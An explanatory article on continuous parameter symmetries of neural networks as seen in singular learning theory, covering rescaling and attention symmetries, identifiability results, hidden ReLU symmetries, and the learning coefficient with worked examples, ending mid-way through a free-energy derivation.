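# Continuous symmetries of trained neural networks in singular learning theory, and how to compute them

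## Background: weights, functions and the set of best parameters

A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. Training changes these numbers until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Many different settings of the numbers can produce exactly the same function, and often one can move continuously from one such setting to another without changing any output. A parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the function the same. It is continuous if it can be applied by arbitrarily small amounts, and discrete otherwise. The best parameters of a network therefore usually form curves and surfaces, some of which cross, whereas a textbook statistical model has a single best point. Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is the branch of Bayesian statistics that studies models whose best parameters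 form such sets.

### Parameters, functions and symmetries

Let w be the vector of all the weights and biases of a network, and p the number of its entries. The architecture fixes a map that takes each w to a function from inputs to outputs. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, call this the realization map and treat it as the first in a sequence of maps that ends in a single number, the error. Each map can lose information. For example, two parameter vectors may give the same function, and two different functions may have the same error. A parameter symmetry changes w without changing the function it gives.

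Symmetries form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two in succession. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of the six rotations and reflections that map an equilateral triangle onto itself. This group is discrete, as is the group that swaps hidden neurons together with their connections. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) distinguishes these swaps from the continuous rescaling of weights. The rotations of a turntable are an example of a continuous group. They carry a coin on the turntable around a circle, which is the coin's orbit, the set of all positions that the group can reach from one start. The generator is the direction in which the coin starts to move when the table turns slightly.

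The loss is a number that is small when the network's outputs are good, and its average over the data distribution is the expected loss. The excess loss K(w) is the expected loss at w minus the lowest expected loss the network can reach. The set of optima W0 is the set of all w with K(w) = 0. If the network can represent the true function exactly, W0 is the set of all parameters that the realization map sends to that function, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) writes it in that form.

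### One neuron

Two parameters are enough to show all of this. Take a single neuron with output q·ReLU(wx), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and zero otherwise, and let it learn the function ReLU(x). (In this example w is one number, and the parameter is the pair (w, q).) For positive w the factor comes out of the ReLU, the output is wq·ReLU(x), and the expected squared error is

K(w, q) = (wq − 1)²

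up to a constant factor that depends on how widely the inputs spread. Inputs spread evenly between −√6 and √6 make the factor exactly 1. A negative w gives a neuron that is active only on negative inputs, where the target is zero, so its error is never lower than that of a neuron that outputs nothing. The best parameters are therefore the pairs with wq = 1 and w positive, one branch of a hyperbola. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, calls the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)² "the most simple neural network".

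This curve is the orbit of a symmetry. Multiplying w by a positive number g and dividing q by g leaves the product wq unchanged. This moves (1, 1) to (g, 1/g), and these points make up all of W0 as g ranges over the positive numbers. If g = 1 + t for a small positive t, w grows by tw and q shrinks by about tq, so the generator is (w, −q). At a point (α, 1/α) of the curve, it is (α, −1/α).

### Curvature at an optimum

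The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues tell how sharply the ground curves as one steps off in each direction. For the neuron the second derivatives are 2q² in w, 2w² in q, and 4wq − 2 for the mixed term, so at (α, 1/α) the Hessian has the rows

(2/α², 2) and (2, 2α²).

Multiplying this matrix by (α, −1/α) gives 2/α − 2/α in the first row and 2α − 2α in the second, both zero. This vector is therefore a null direction, one in which the loss has zero second derivative. It is also tangent to W0, because its slope, −1/α², equals that of the curve q = 1/w at w = α. The other eigenvector, (1/α, α), is perpendicular to the curve and has eigenvalue 2(α² + 1/α²). Ersoy and colleagues find the same pair, a tangent (a, −b) and a normal (b, a), for any positive target product.

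The generator turned up as the null vector because the Hessian times the generator is zero at every optimum. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) gives the short proof. The loss is constant along every orbit, so the gradient has no component along the generator at any parameter. Differentiating this identity shows that the Hessian times the generator, plus a term that contains the gradient, equals zero. At an optimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian times the generator is zero too.

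Elsewhere the second term matters. At (2, 2), for example, the loss is constant along the orbit wq = 4, but the Hessian has the eigenvalue −6 in the direction (2, −2), because the orbit curves away from its tangent line and the gradient of the loss is nonzero there.

Bending also explains why null directions and flat directions differ. A direction is flat if a path that starts along it can continue for some distance through W0, curving where W0 curves, with no change in loss. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) leaves the hyperbola slightly and raises K to 0.0001. An equally long step across the valley, to (1.1, 1.1), raises K to 0.0441. The first direction is null, and it is also flat because a path that starts along it can follow the hyperbola and keep K at zero.

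Some null directions cannot be corrected in this way. If the same neuron has target zero instead of ReLU(x), the excess loss is w²q², and W0 consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this loss as a first example of a singularity, a point where W0 is not a smooth curve or surface. Every second derivative is zero at the origin, so every direction is null, but only the two axes are flat. Along the diagonal w = q = t, for example, the loss rises as t⁴. The rescaling symmetry gives neither flat direction at the origin, because its generator (w, −q) is zero there.

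Statisticians usually describe this kind of degeneracy with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's predicted probabilities change as the parameters move. It is the gradient of the log-probability of an outcome times its own transpose, averaged over the outcomes that the model predicts. If the loss is the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened) and the model can represent the truth, then the Fisher information at an optimum equals the Hessian of K. The same holds for squared error, up to a constant factor, if one treats the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. Away from the optimum, the two matrices differ. Rescaling never changes a prediction, so (2, −2) is a null vector of the Fisher matrix at (2, 2), but the Hessian has negative curvature in that direction.

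*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines a regular model as one in which different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix has no null direction anywhere. All other models are singular. The term can be misleading because a singular model's W0 may have no singularities. For example, the neuron is a singular model even when it learns ReLU(x) and its W0 is a smooth curve. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that being singular is a purely geometric property, which can be defined before choosing a learning method.

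### The training loss has other optima

The expected loss is the average loss over all the data that could occur. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real task, so training lowers the average loss over a finite sample instead. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne says in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the theory concerns the geometry of the expected loss, which he calls the population loss.

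A single neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose the only training example is the input 2 with a slightly wrong label, 2.2. The best parameters for that sample satisfy wq = 1.1, a hyperbola that lies near W0 but never meets it. Now suppose instead that every training input is negative and correctly labelled zero. Every pair with w ≥ 0 then fits perfectly, whatever q is, and so does every pair with q = 0. These optima fill a two-dimensional region, and nearly all of them give wrong outputs for positive inputs. Rescaling is a symmetry in both cases because it does not change the function. The additional freedom in the second case depends on the sample, and a single correctly labelled positive input removes it.

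Large networks have much of this additional freedom. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. Large networks also reach zero training error on random labels. Parameters that fit the sample perfectly can give very different outputs on other inputs, so a claim that a direction is flat means little unless we know which of the two losses it refers to.

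### Why researchers study the set of optima

Model complexity is one reason. Classical statistics penalizes a model by ½ log n for each parameter, where n is the number of data points. This would count two parameters for the neuron, although near the curve only the product wq affects its output. *The Local Learning Coefficient* proposes a complexity measure that accounts for this kind of degeneracy, and estimates it for image models, transformer language models and deep linear networks (stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them) of up to 100 million parameters.

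Complexity in turn bears on generalisation, which is how well a network predicts new data. Bounds based on parameter counts cannot explain why a network that can memorise noise generalises at all. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes two lines of research on this puzzle, one starting from the flatness or sharpness of a minimum and the other from singularities.

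According to Josz, flatness has no commonly agreed definition. Some researchers use the trace of the Hessian, some its largest eigenvalue, and some the volume of a low-loss region. On the neuron's curve, the largest eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), but the function is the same at both points, so this eigenvalue alone cannot determine how well a function generalises. It can also be the same at minima around which the loss grows differently. In Josz's example, x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, the largest eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum, but the fourth-order growth varies between minima and vanishes only at the origin. Gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges to the origin.

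The same geometry affects comparisons between trained networks. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero excess loss, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), has an excess loss of about 4.1, roughly four times that of a neuron that always outputs zero. A path along the hyperbola joins the two points and keeps the excess loss at zero. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) connects this geometry with the search for low-loss paths between separately trained networks. It notes that the theory makes such paths plausible, but that only experiments can show whether one exists in a given case.

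This matters more for interpretability, which tries to find out how a network computes its answers. Levine observes that two networks can fit the same data by different internal mechanisms and be indistinguishable on test data from the same distribution, yet may behave differently once the inputs change. The shape of the loss around each solution is one of the few things that might distinguish them.

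Researchers disagree about where the freedom in a network's weights mainly comes from. Some emphasize the architecture. Zhao and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the redundancy to symmetries, and Kühn and Rosenow trace the mass of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues to symmetries that the nonlinearity breaks only weakly. Singular learning theorists attach more importance to the singularities of W0. Murfet told Filan that symmetry is a usable first approximation but not a sufficient concept. In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) argue that counting flat directions cannot account for the degeneracy of deep networks. They instead use the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Two online essays, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong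 about it* and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argue that approximate flatness matters more than exact singularities at realistic dataset sizes, and that predictions based on exact singularities may hold only once the data are roughly exponential in the size of the model. The dispute depends on which flat directions exist beyond those of the architecture, how many of them the Hessian can reveal, and when a count of symmetries gives the right complexity. It also depends on what training does to these directions and what is feasible to compute for a network of practical size.

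## The view that flat directions are symmetries of the architecture

Some symmetries of a network's weights follow from its architecture alone, so they are the same for every dataset and every loss. They leave the network's output exactly unchanged on every input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Anyone who knows the architecture can list these symmetries before training begins, then count the flat directions they produce and divide them out.

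### Symmetries between neighbouring layers

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, derive most of the known continuous symmetries from one identity. Take two layers with output Uσ(Vx), where V and U are weight matrices and σ is the activation function of the h hidden neurons between them. Suppose that an invertible matrix g can pass through σ, possibly in altered form, so that σ(gz) = π(g)σ(z) for every z. If one replaces V by gV and U by Uπ(g)⁻¹, the output is

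Uπ(g)⁻¹σ(gVx) = Uπ(g)⁻¹π(g)σ(Vx) = Uσ(Vx),

the same as before. The amount of symmetry depends on how many matrices can pass through σ.

For ReLU these include the diagonal matrices with positive entries, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every c > 0. The single-neuron rescaling therefore applies to every hidden neuron, with the bias scaled like the incoming weights, and gives one flat direction per neuron. In a convolutional layer one filter computes a whole channel, so there is one scaling factor per channel. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) analyzes the symmetries of dense, convolutional and residual layers and uses them to tighten bounds on the complexity of such networks. With tanh, only sign flips and permutations of neurons commute with the activation, and these are discrete, so they give no flat directions.

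If the layers have no activation function between them, every invertible matrix passes through. The invertible h × h matrices form a group of dimension h², which mathematicians call the general linear group GL(h). A very wide hidden layer has fewer than h² flat directions, because some matrices g change neither U nor V. With one input, two hidden units and one output, for example, the output depends on the four weights only through the number u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, so three directions are flat and not four. In general there are h² directions if h is at most the larger of the input width n and the output width m, and h(n + m) − nm if h is larger. (For ReLU layers wider than both neighbours, the same paper lists max(n, m) directions. This looks like a slip, since each neuron's factor moves only that neuron's own weights and h neurons therefore give h independent directions.)

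Two other symmetries need no compensating change in the next layer. One comes from batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by c > 0 multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by c, so the factor cancels. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the symmetry slightly inexact.

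Softmax turns scores z₁, …, z_k into probabilities exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same number a to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(a), so the probabilities do not change. Adding the same vector v to every row of the last weight matrix adds v·x to every score, where x is the output of the last hidden layer, so this also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A last hidden layer of width n gives n such directions, and the output biases give one more.

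### Symmetries in transformers

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K turn the vectors x and y of two tokens into shorter vectors, and the inner product of these is the score of the pair:

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y.

W_Q and W_K affect the attention score only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible g, replacing W_Q by gW_Q and W_K by (gᵀ)⁻¹W_K gives W_Qᵀgᵀ(gᵀ)⁻¹W_K, which is the same product. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows only rotations and reflections because it multiplies both matrices by the same g, instead of using the inverse transpose for W_K.

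A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head averages the vectors W_V y with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Since averaging is linear, W_V and W_O act like adjacent linear layers, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. A head of size d thus has d² flat directions between query and key and another d² between value and output. A bias on the keys has no effect in this basic design, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query.

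Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of the query-key freedom. It groups the d coordinates into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. For tokens at positions t and s, the score becomes xᵀW_QᵀR(s − t)W_K y, where R(s − t) is the combined rotation. The matrices gᵀ and (gᵀ)⁻¹ are now on either side of R(s − t), and they cancel only if gᵀ commutes with R(s − t) for every distance. A matrix that commutes with all these rotations must rotate and scale each pair separately. This leaves two directions per pair, so a head of size 64 has 64 query-key directions instead of 4,096.

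*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same group and shows that it depends on the speeds being different. If m pairs had the same speed, together they would have 2m² directions instead of 2m. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) infers from the smaller group that rotary attention can represent more functions, and offers this as a reason for its popularity. The weights that no longer belong to a symmetry do affect the function, but counting directions doesn't show whether the additional functions are useful.

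Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the heads in a group must then use the same g. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines this constraint with the one from rotary encoding and finds G·d query-key directions for G groups, compared with H·d² for H ordinary heads of size d. With 32 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups, the number falls from 524,288 to 1,024 per layer. The number of value-output directions falls only to 131,072, or one invertible matrix per group, because rotary encoding does not affect them.

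The feedforward layers of these models usually have a gate. In the SwiGLU design, the layer computes two vectors from the same input, a "gate" vector and an "up" vector. It applies a smooth function, SiLU, to the gate vector, multiplies the two entry by entry, and passes the result through a "down" matrix. SiLU lacks ReLU's scaling property, so the gate weights must stay fixed. The up vector enters linearly, so multiplying one channel's up weights by c and dividing its down weights by c leaves the layer's output unchanged. Kim (2026) uses this rescaling in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Bento and Seabra (2026) explain in *Gauge Quant* that general rotations do not preserve the output, because they mix channels while SiLU and the multiplication act on each channel separately. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a LLaMA-style block with rotary encoding, grouped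 queries and SwiGLU keeps all three paired rescalings, of query with key, value with output, and up with down.

Another symmetry rotates the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. If the model normalises this vector only by its length, one can rotate it throughout the model and undo the rotation in the matrices that read from it. Bento and Seabra mention SliceGPT, a compression method that uses this symmetry. François and Ravera do not count the rotation as a redundancy of the parameters, because the token vectors rotate along with the weights. In a complete model, however, the token vectors come from an embedding table that is part of the parameters, so the rotation is a parameter symmetry.

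### How many directions there are

| Component | Flat directions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer of width h | h | 512 for h = 512 |
| Linear layers with h units between them | h², fewer if h is very large | 3 for widths 1-2-1 |
| Batch normalisation | 1 per normalised neuron | 512 for 512 neurons |
| Softmax output after a layer of width n | n + 1, with biases | 513 for n = 512 |
| Query and key, head size d | d² | 4,096 for d = 64 |
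| Query and key with rotary encoding | d | 64 for d = 64 |
| Value and output, head size d | d² | 4,096 for d = 64 |
| SwiGLU layer | 1 per channel | 11,008 in a layer of LLaMA-2 7B |
| Rotations of a residual stream of width D | D(D − 1)/2 | 294,528 for D = 768 |

These numbers are small compared with the number of parameters. A ReLU network for recognising handwritten digits, with layer widths 784-512-512-10, has 669,706 parameters and 1,024 rescaling directions, or 0.15%. A softmax at the end raises the share to 0.23%. Attention has proportionally more. A head of size 64 in a model of width 768 has 98,304 query and key weights and 4,096 directions between them, or 4.2%. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads of this size, with about 1.18 million directions in total, just under 1% of its 124 million parameters. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA-2 7B, which has rotary encoding and gated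 layers, has about 17 million directions inside the layers and 8.4 million rotations of the residual stream, together roughly 0.4% of its parameters.

The count is even smaller for the training objective if it includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Bento and Seabra point out that rotations and reflections don't change this penalty, but other invertible matrices do. The penalty therefore leaves 2,016 of the 4,096 query-key directions in a head of size 64. It leaves none of the ReLU rescalings, because it has a single minimum along each neuron's orbit.

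Architectural symmetries certainly exist, but they are too few to explain all the flatness observed in trained networks, such as the large number of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. Either the list above is incomplete, or the rest of the flatness has another source.

### Whether the list is complete

Mathematicians have studied whether such lists of symmetries are complete as a problem of identifiability, which is the extent to which a network's function determines its weights. A parameter is identifiable if the known symmetries relate it to every other parameter that gives the same function.

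The results are strongest for tanh. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips, if neither has a superfluous neuron. A neuron is superfluous if it is constant, if its outgoing weights are all zero, or if it duplicates another neuron up to sign. Parameters with a superfluous neuron have zero volume, so almost all parameters are identifiable up to permutations and sign flips. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen described the group of these symmetries in 1993, which has 2ʰ·h! elements for h hidden neurons. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) remarks that their theory of this group is fairly complete but does not quite rule out continuous symmetries.

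Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves a similar theorem for deep tanh networks. The theorem requires the weights and biases to be nonzero, the biases within a layer to differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights not to be simple fractions. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) stress that the earlier uniqueness results depend on genericity conditions like these, which exclude coincidences among the weights.

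The excluded parameters have zero volume, but they can include all the best ones. If a task needs fewer neurons than the network has, every parameter that solves it exactly has superfluous neurons. The theorem does not apply to any of these parameters, so its conclusion may fail at all of them.

ReLU networks are harder to analyse. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhao and colleagues report that Petzka and colleagues proved permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off along the same line or hyperplane. For deeper networks, Phuong and Lampert proved a weaker theorem in 2020. They assumed that layer widths never increase from input to output and that the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, and showed that some open set of parameters is then identifiable if compared only with other generic parameters. This set has positive volume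 but may cover only a small part of the parameter space.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removed the condition on decreasing widths and the restriction to generic alternatives. Its theorem covers every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. The proof uses the creases that ReLU neurons make in the network's function where their inputs cross zero. First-layer neurons produce straight creases, and the crease of a later neuron changes direction where it crosses the crease of an earlier one. If enough creases meet, their pattern shows which layer each neuron belongs to, and their positions determine the weights up to scale. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) had already used this idea in a practical method for extracting weights.

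Grillo and Montúfar define the functional dimension of an architecture as the largest number of independent ways that small weight changes can change the function. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, or 668,682 for the 784-512-512-10 network. A continuous symmetry other than rescaling would lower this number if it acted on the whole parameter space. Rescaling is therefore the only continuous symmetry that a ReLU architecture has everywhere, and any other acts on only part of the space.

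The symmetries of transformers are less certain. Zhao and colleagues cite a complete list of symmetries for attention without softmax, by Henry and colleagues. Henry and colleagues also conjecture, with numerical support, that softmax removes only one of them, which rescales the query-key product and the value matrix by inverse factors.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

Parameters outside the identifiable set can have additional ways to change without affecting the network's function, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call hidden symmetries. The simplest cause is a neuron that never becomes active. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only inputs that are zero or positive, so if its weights and bias are all negative, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect, and neither does any change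 to its outgoing weights. The same is true of all nearby parameters, so parameters with hidden symmetries occupy a positive volume in every ReLU network with two or more hidden layers. If signs are random, the weights and bias are all negative for one in 64 neurons with five incoming weights, and for almost none with 512.

Grigsby and colleagues describe three other causes. Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. The ReLUs of a later layer may flatten a region of inputs, so weights that affect only this region lose their influence. The outputs of a hidden layer may also lie in a plane or another flat subset of lower dimension, at least on the inputs that activate a given neuron in the next layer. That neuron's weights can then change in any way that preserves its values on this subset. Removing unneeded neurons does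 not always eliminate hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of parameters that have continuous hidden symmetries even though no smaller version of the network can compute the same function.

To find out how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several small architectures. For each network, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many random inputs and used the rank of the resulting matrix to estimate the functional dimension. A rank equal to the theoretical maximum rules out continuous hidden symmetries. With three hidden layers, 25% of the networks reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%.

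The input dimension grew with the width in these runs. When the experimenters fixed it at 5, wider networks reached the maximum slightly less often. Their explanation is that creases are more likely to meet in a space of higher dimension, while greater depth makes inactive neurons and flattened regions more likely. They could not fully confirm this because the estimated dimensions clustered at intervals equal to the width, whereas a neuron that never fires should lower the dimension by twice the width and a pair of neurons that are never active together should lower it by one.

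These percentages may not hold for large trained networks, because the networks tested were untrained and at most 15 neurons wide. Using a finite sample of inputs can also make the rank too low, but never too high. Smooth functions such as tanh and SiLU are not constant on any interval, so a SwiGLU layer has no exact counterpart to a neuron that never fires. Still, the experiment shows that identifiable parameters can be a small minority in a deep ReLU network. A network's hidden symmetries depend on its particular weights, so the architecture alone does not determine them.

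### Working on the quotient

Once we know the symmetries, we can treat each orbit as a single point, which gives the quotient of the parameter space by the group. For the single neuron with positive w, each orbit is a curve on which wq has a constant value v, so the quotient is a line with coordinate v. The loss on this line is (v − 1)², which has a single minimum at v = 1 and positive curvature there. The quotient therefore has no flat direction, and v still determines the function completely.

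Statisticians have another reason to prefer this space. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* notes that data can identify at most the class of equivalent parameters. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore aims to recover the parameters only up to permutation and rescaling.

One can calculate on the quotient either by picking a standard member of each orbit, for example by scaling the incoming weights of every ReLU neuron to length one, or by using quantities that the symmetries do not change. Stock and Gribonval construct such quantities for ReLU networks in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021). The natural ones are products of weights along paths from input to output. A path enters and leaves each of its hidden neurons once, so the factors c and 1/c cancel. The drawback is the number of paths, which exceeds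 two billion in the 784-512-512-10 network.

For attention, François and Ravera propose working directly with the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. For the example head of size 64, W_QᵀW_K is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. The matrices of rank exactly 64 form a surface of dimension 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208, which equals the number of original weights (98,304) minus the number of symmetry directions (4,096).

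Ignoring the quotient can lead to mistakes. Kim multiplied the query weights of attention heads by various factors, divided the key weights by the same factors, and confirmed that the predictions didn't change. But the gradients changed, and so did a ranking that practitioners use to decide which heads to remove. In the largest of 14 tests, on a text classifier called ELECTRA, the rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Kim also proves that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking, as long as the gradients are nonzero. The remedies are to balance the paired matrices before measuring, or to use a score that is constant on each orbit.

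The quotient has its own problems where orbits differ in dimension. If the single neuron has target zero, its optima are the two axes, which form five orbits: the origin and four half-axes. All five compute the zero function, so the quotient still has five points for one function, and every half-axis comes arbitrarily close to the origin. Using v = wq as the coordinate merges the five into one point and turns the loss into v², which looks like the loss of a regular one-parameter model. This hides the crossing at the origin, but the crossing remains in the original weights, where gradient descent and Bayesian inference normally operate.

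## The view from singular learning theory

Treating each orbit as a single point discards information about the volume around each parameter, which Bayesian learning depends on. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the probability that each parameter gives to the data, then rescales the result to a total of one to get the posterior. After n data points, this has scaled the density at a parameter with excess loss K(w) by a factor of about exp(−nK(w)) relative to an optimum. The factor is close to 1 when K is far below 1/n and close to 0 when K is far above it, so the learner averages over the region where K is at most about 1/n. Watanabe's theory describes how the volume of this region shrinks as n grows.

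### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, within some bounded region. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, summarises the theory and its conditions. The main condition is that K is analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series around every point. For small ε, the volume then follows the law

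V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a whole number between 1 and p. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and m is its multiplicity. Restricting the volume to a small ball around one parameter gives the local values of both. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes λ as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error.

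For the loss K = x² + y², the region K ≤ ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With p squares instead of two, the region is a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(p/2). A regular model has a single optimum with positive curvature in every direction, so a smooth change of coordinates turns its K into a sum of p squares, which gives λ = p/2.

The single neuron that learns the ReLU function has the loss K = (xy − 1)², where x and y are its two weights. K ≤ ε means that xy lies between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε, so at a given x, y can vary over an interval of length 2√ε/x. Integrating this length from x = 1/2 to x = 2 gives an area of 2√ε·log 4, or about 2.8√ε. A longer stretch of the hyperbola would change the constant but not the exponent, so m = 1 and the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter, although the neuron has two.

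If the target is zero, the loss is (xy)² and W0 consists of two crossing axes. Let x and y range from −1 to 1, and write δ for √ε. In the quadrant where both are positive, K ≤ ε means that y ≤ δ/x. Every y qualifies if x is below δ, which gives an area of δ. For larger x, the area is the integral of δ/x from δ to 1, which is δ·log(1/δ). The four quadrants together have the area

4δ(1 + log(1/δ)) = 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε).

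The term with the logarithm dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the point where the axes cross. Near any other point of the axes, the area is proportional to √ε, as it is for the hyperbola.

A loss can also have a small λ at an isolated optimum. For the one-parameter loss K(x) = x⁴, the region K ≤ ε runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸ this interval has length 0.02, compared with 0.0002 for x².

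Counting the directions with positive curvature and halving the count gives the correct λ for x² + y² and (xy − 1)², but it wrongly gives zero for x⁴ and the crossing, where the Hessian is zero. The online tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls an effective dimension of zero "ridiculous" in such a case, because the loss does depend on the parameters. It uses the volume exponent instead.

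### Poles and blow-ups

Few losses are simple enough to integrate directly. For the general case, Watanabe uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

This integral is finite for positive z, and it extends to all complex z except for isolated points, its poles, where it becomes infinite. The poles are all negative real numbers, and the one closest to zero is at −λ and has order m. For x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1, with φ = 1, the integral is 2/(4z + 1), which has a pole at −1/4. For (xy)² it is the square of 2/(2z + 1), which has a pole of order two at −1/2. Watanabe's web page *singular learning theory 2* lists the steps that connect this definition with Bayesian learning. One integral transform of ζ gives the density of parameters at each level of loss, and another turns this density into the average of exp(−nK).

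Both examples were easy because the losses are products of powers of single coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that new coordinates can bring any analytic K into this form. The basic step is a blow-up. For x² + y², set x = u and y = uv, so that v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the factor 1 + v² does not affect the exponents because it is never zero. The whole line u = 0 now stands for the origin, with one point for each slope. (A second set of coordinates, with x and y exchanged, covers the vertical line.)

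A small rectangle with sides du and dv in the new coordinates becomes a parallelogram of area |u| du dv in the original ones, so the volume integral acquires a factor |u|. More generally, suppose the loss is u^(2k) and the area factor is |u|^h. Integrating |u|^h over the interval where u^(2k) ≤ ε gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). Here k and h are both 1, so the exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as for the disc.

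When there are several coordinates, each has its own k and h, and so its own value of (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, because for small ε the term with the smallest exponent is the largest. The number of coordinates that share this smallest value is m. A coordinate that does not appear in the loss has k = 0, and its value counts as infinite. A complicated loss may need many blow-ups, which produce several overlapping coordinate systems. In that case λ is the minimum over all the systems, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this minimum in any one system. Since k and h are whole numbers, λ is always rational.

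The same substitution shows that a crossing can lower λ itself. Let K = (xy(x + y))², whose optima form three lines through the origin. At any other point on these lines, K behaves like the square of one coordinate, so λ = 1/2. At the origin, the substitution gives K = u⁶v²(1 + v)². The coordinate u yields (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, while v and 1 + v each yield 1/2, so λ is the smaller value, 1/3. Scaling confirms this. Multiplying x and y by t multiplies K by t⁶ and areas by t², so the region K ≤ ε has area proportional to ε^(2/6) = ε^(1/3).

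### Free energy and generalisation

The free energy is F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, where Lₙ is the average log loss on n data points. The integral is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and its prior gave to the data before seeing any of them. To see how λ enters, replace Lₙ(w) by its value at an optimum w₀ plus K(w). The integral then becomes exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times the average of exp(−nK), and this average is roughly V(1/n), up to a constant factor. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives

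F ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

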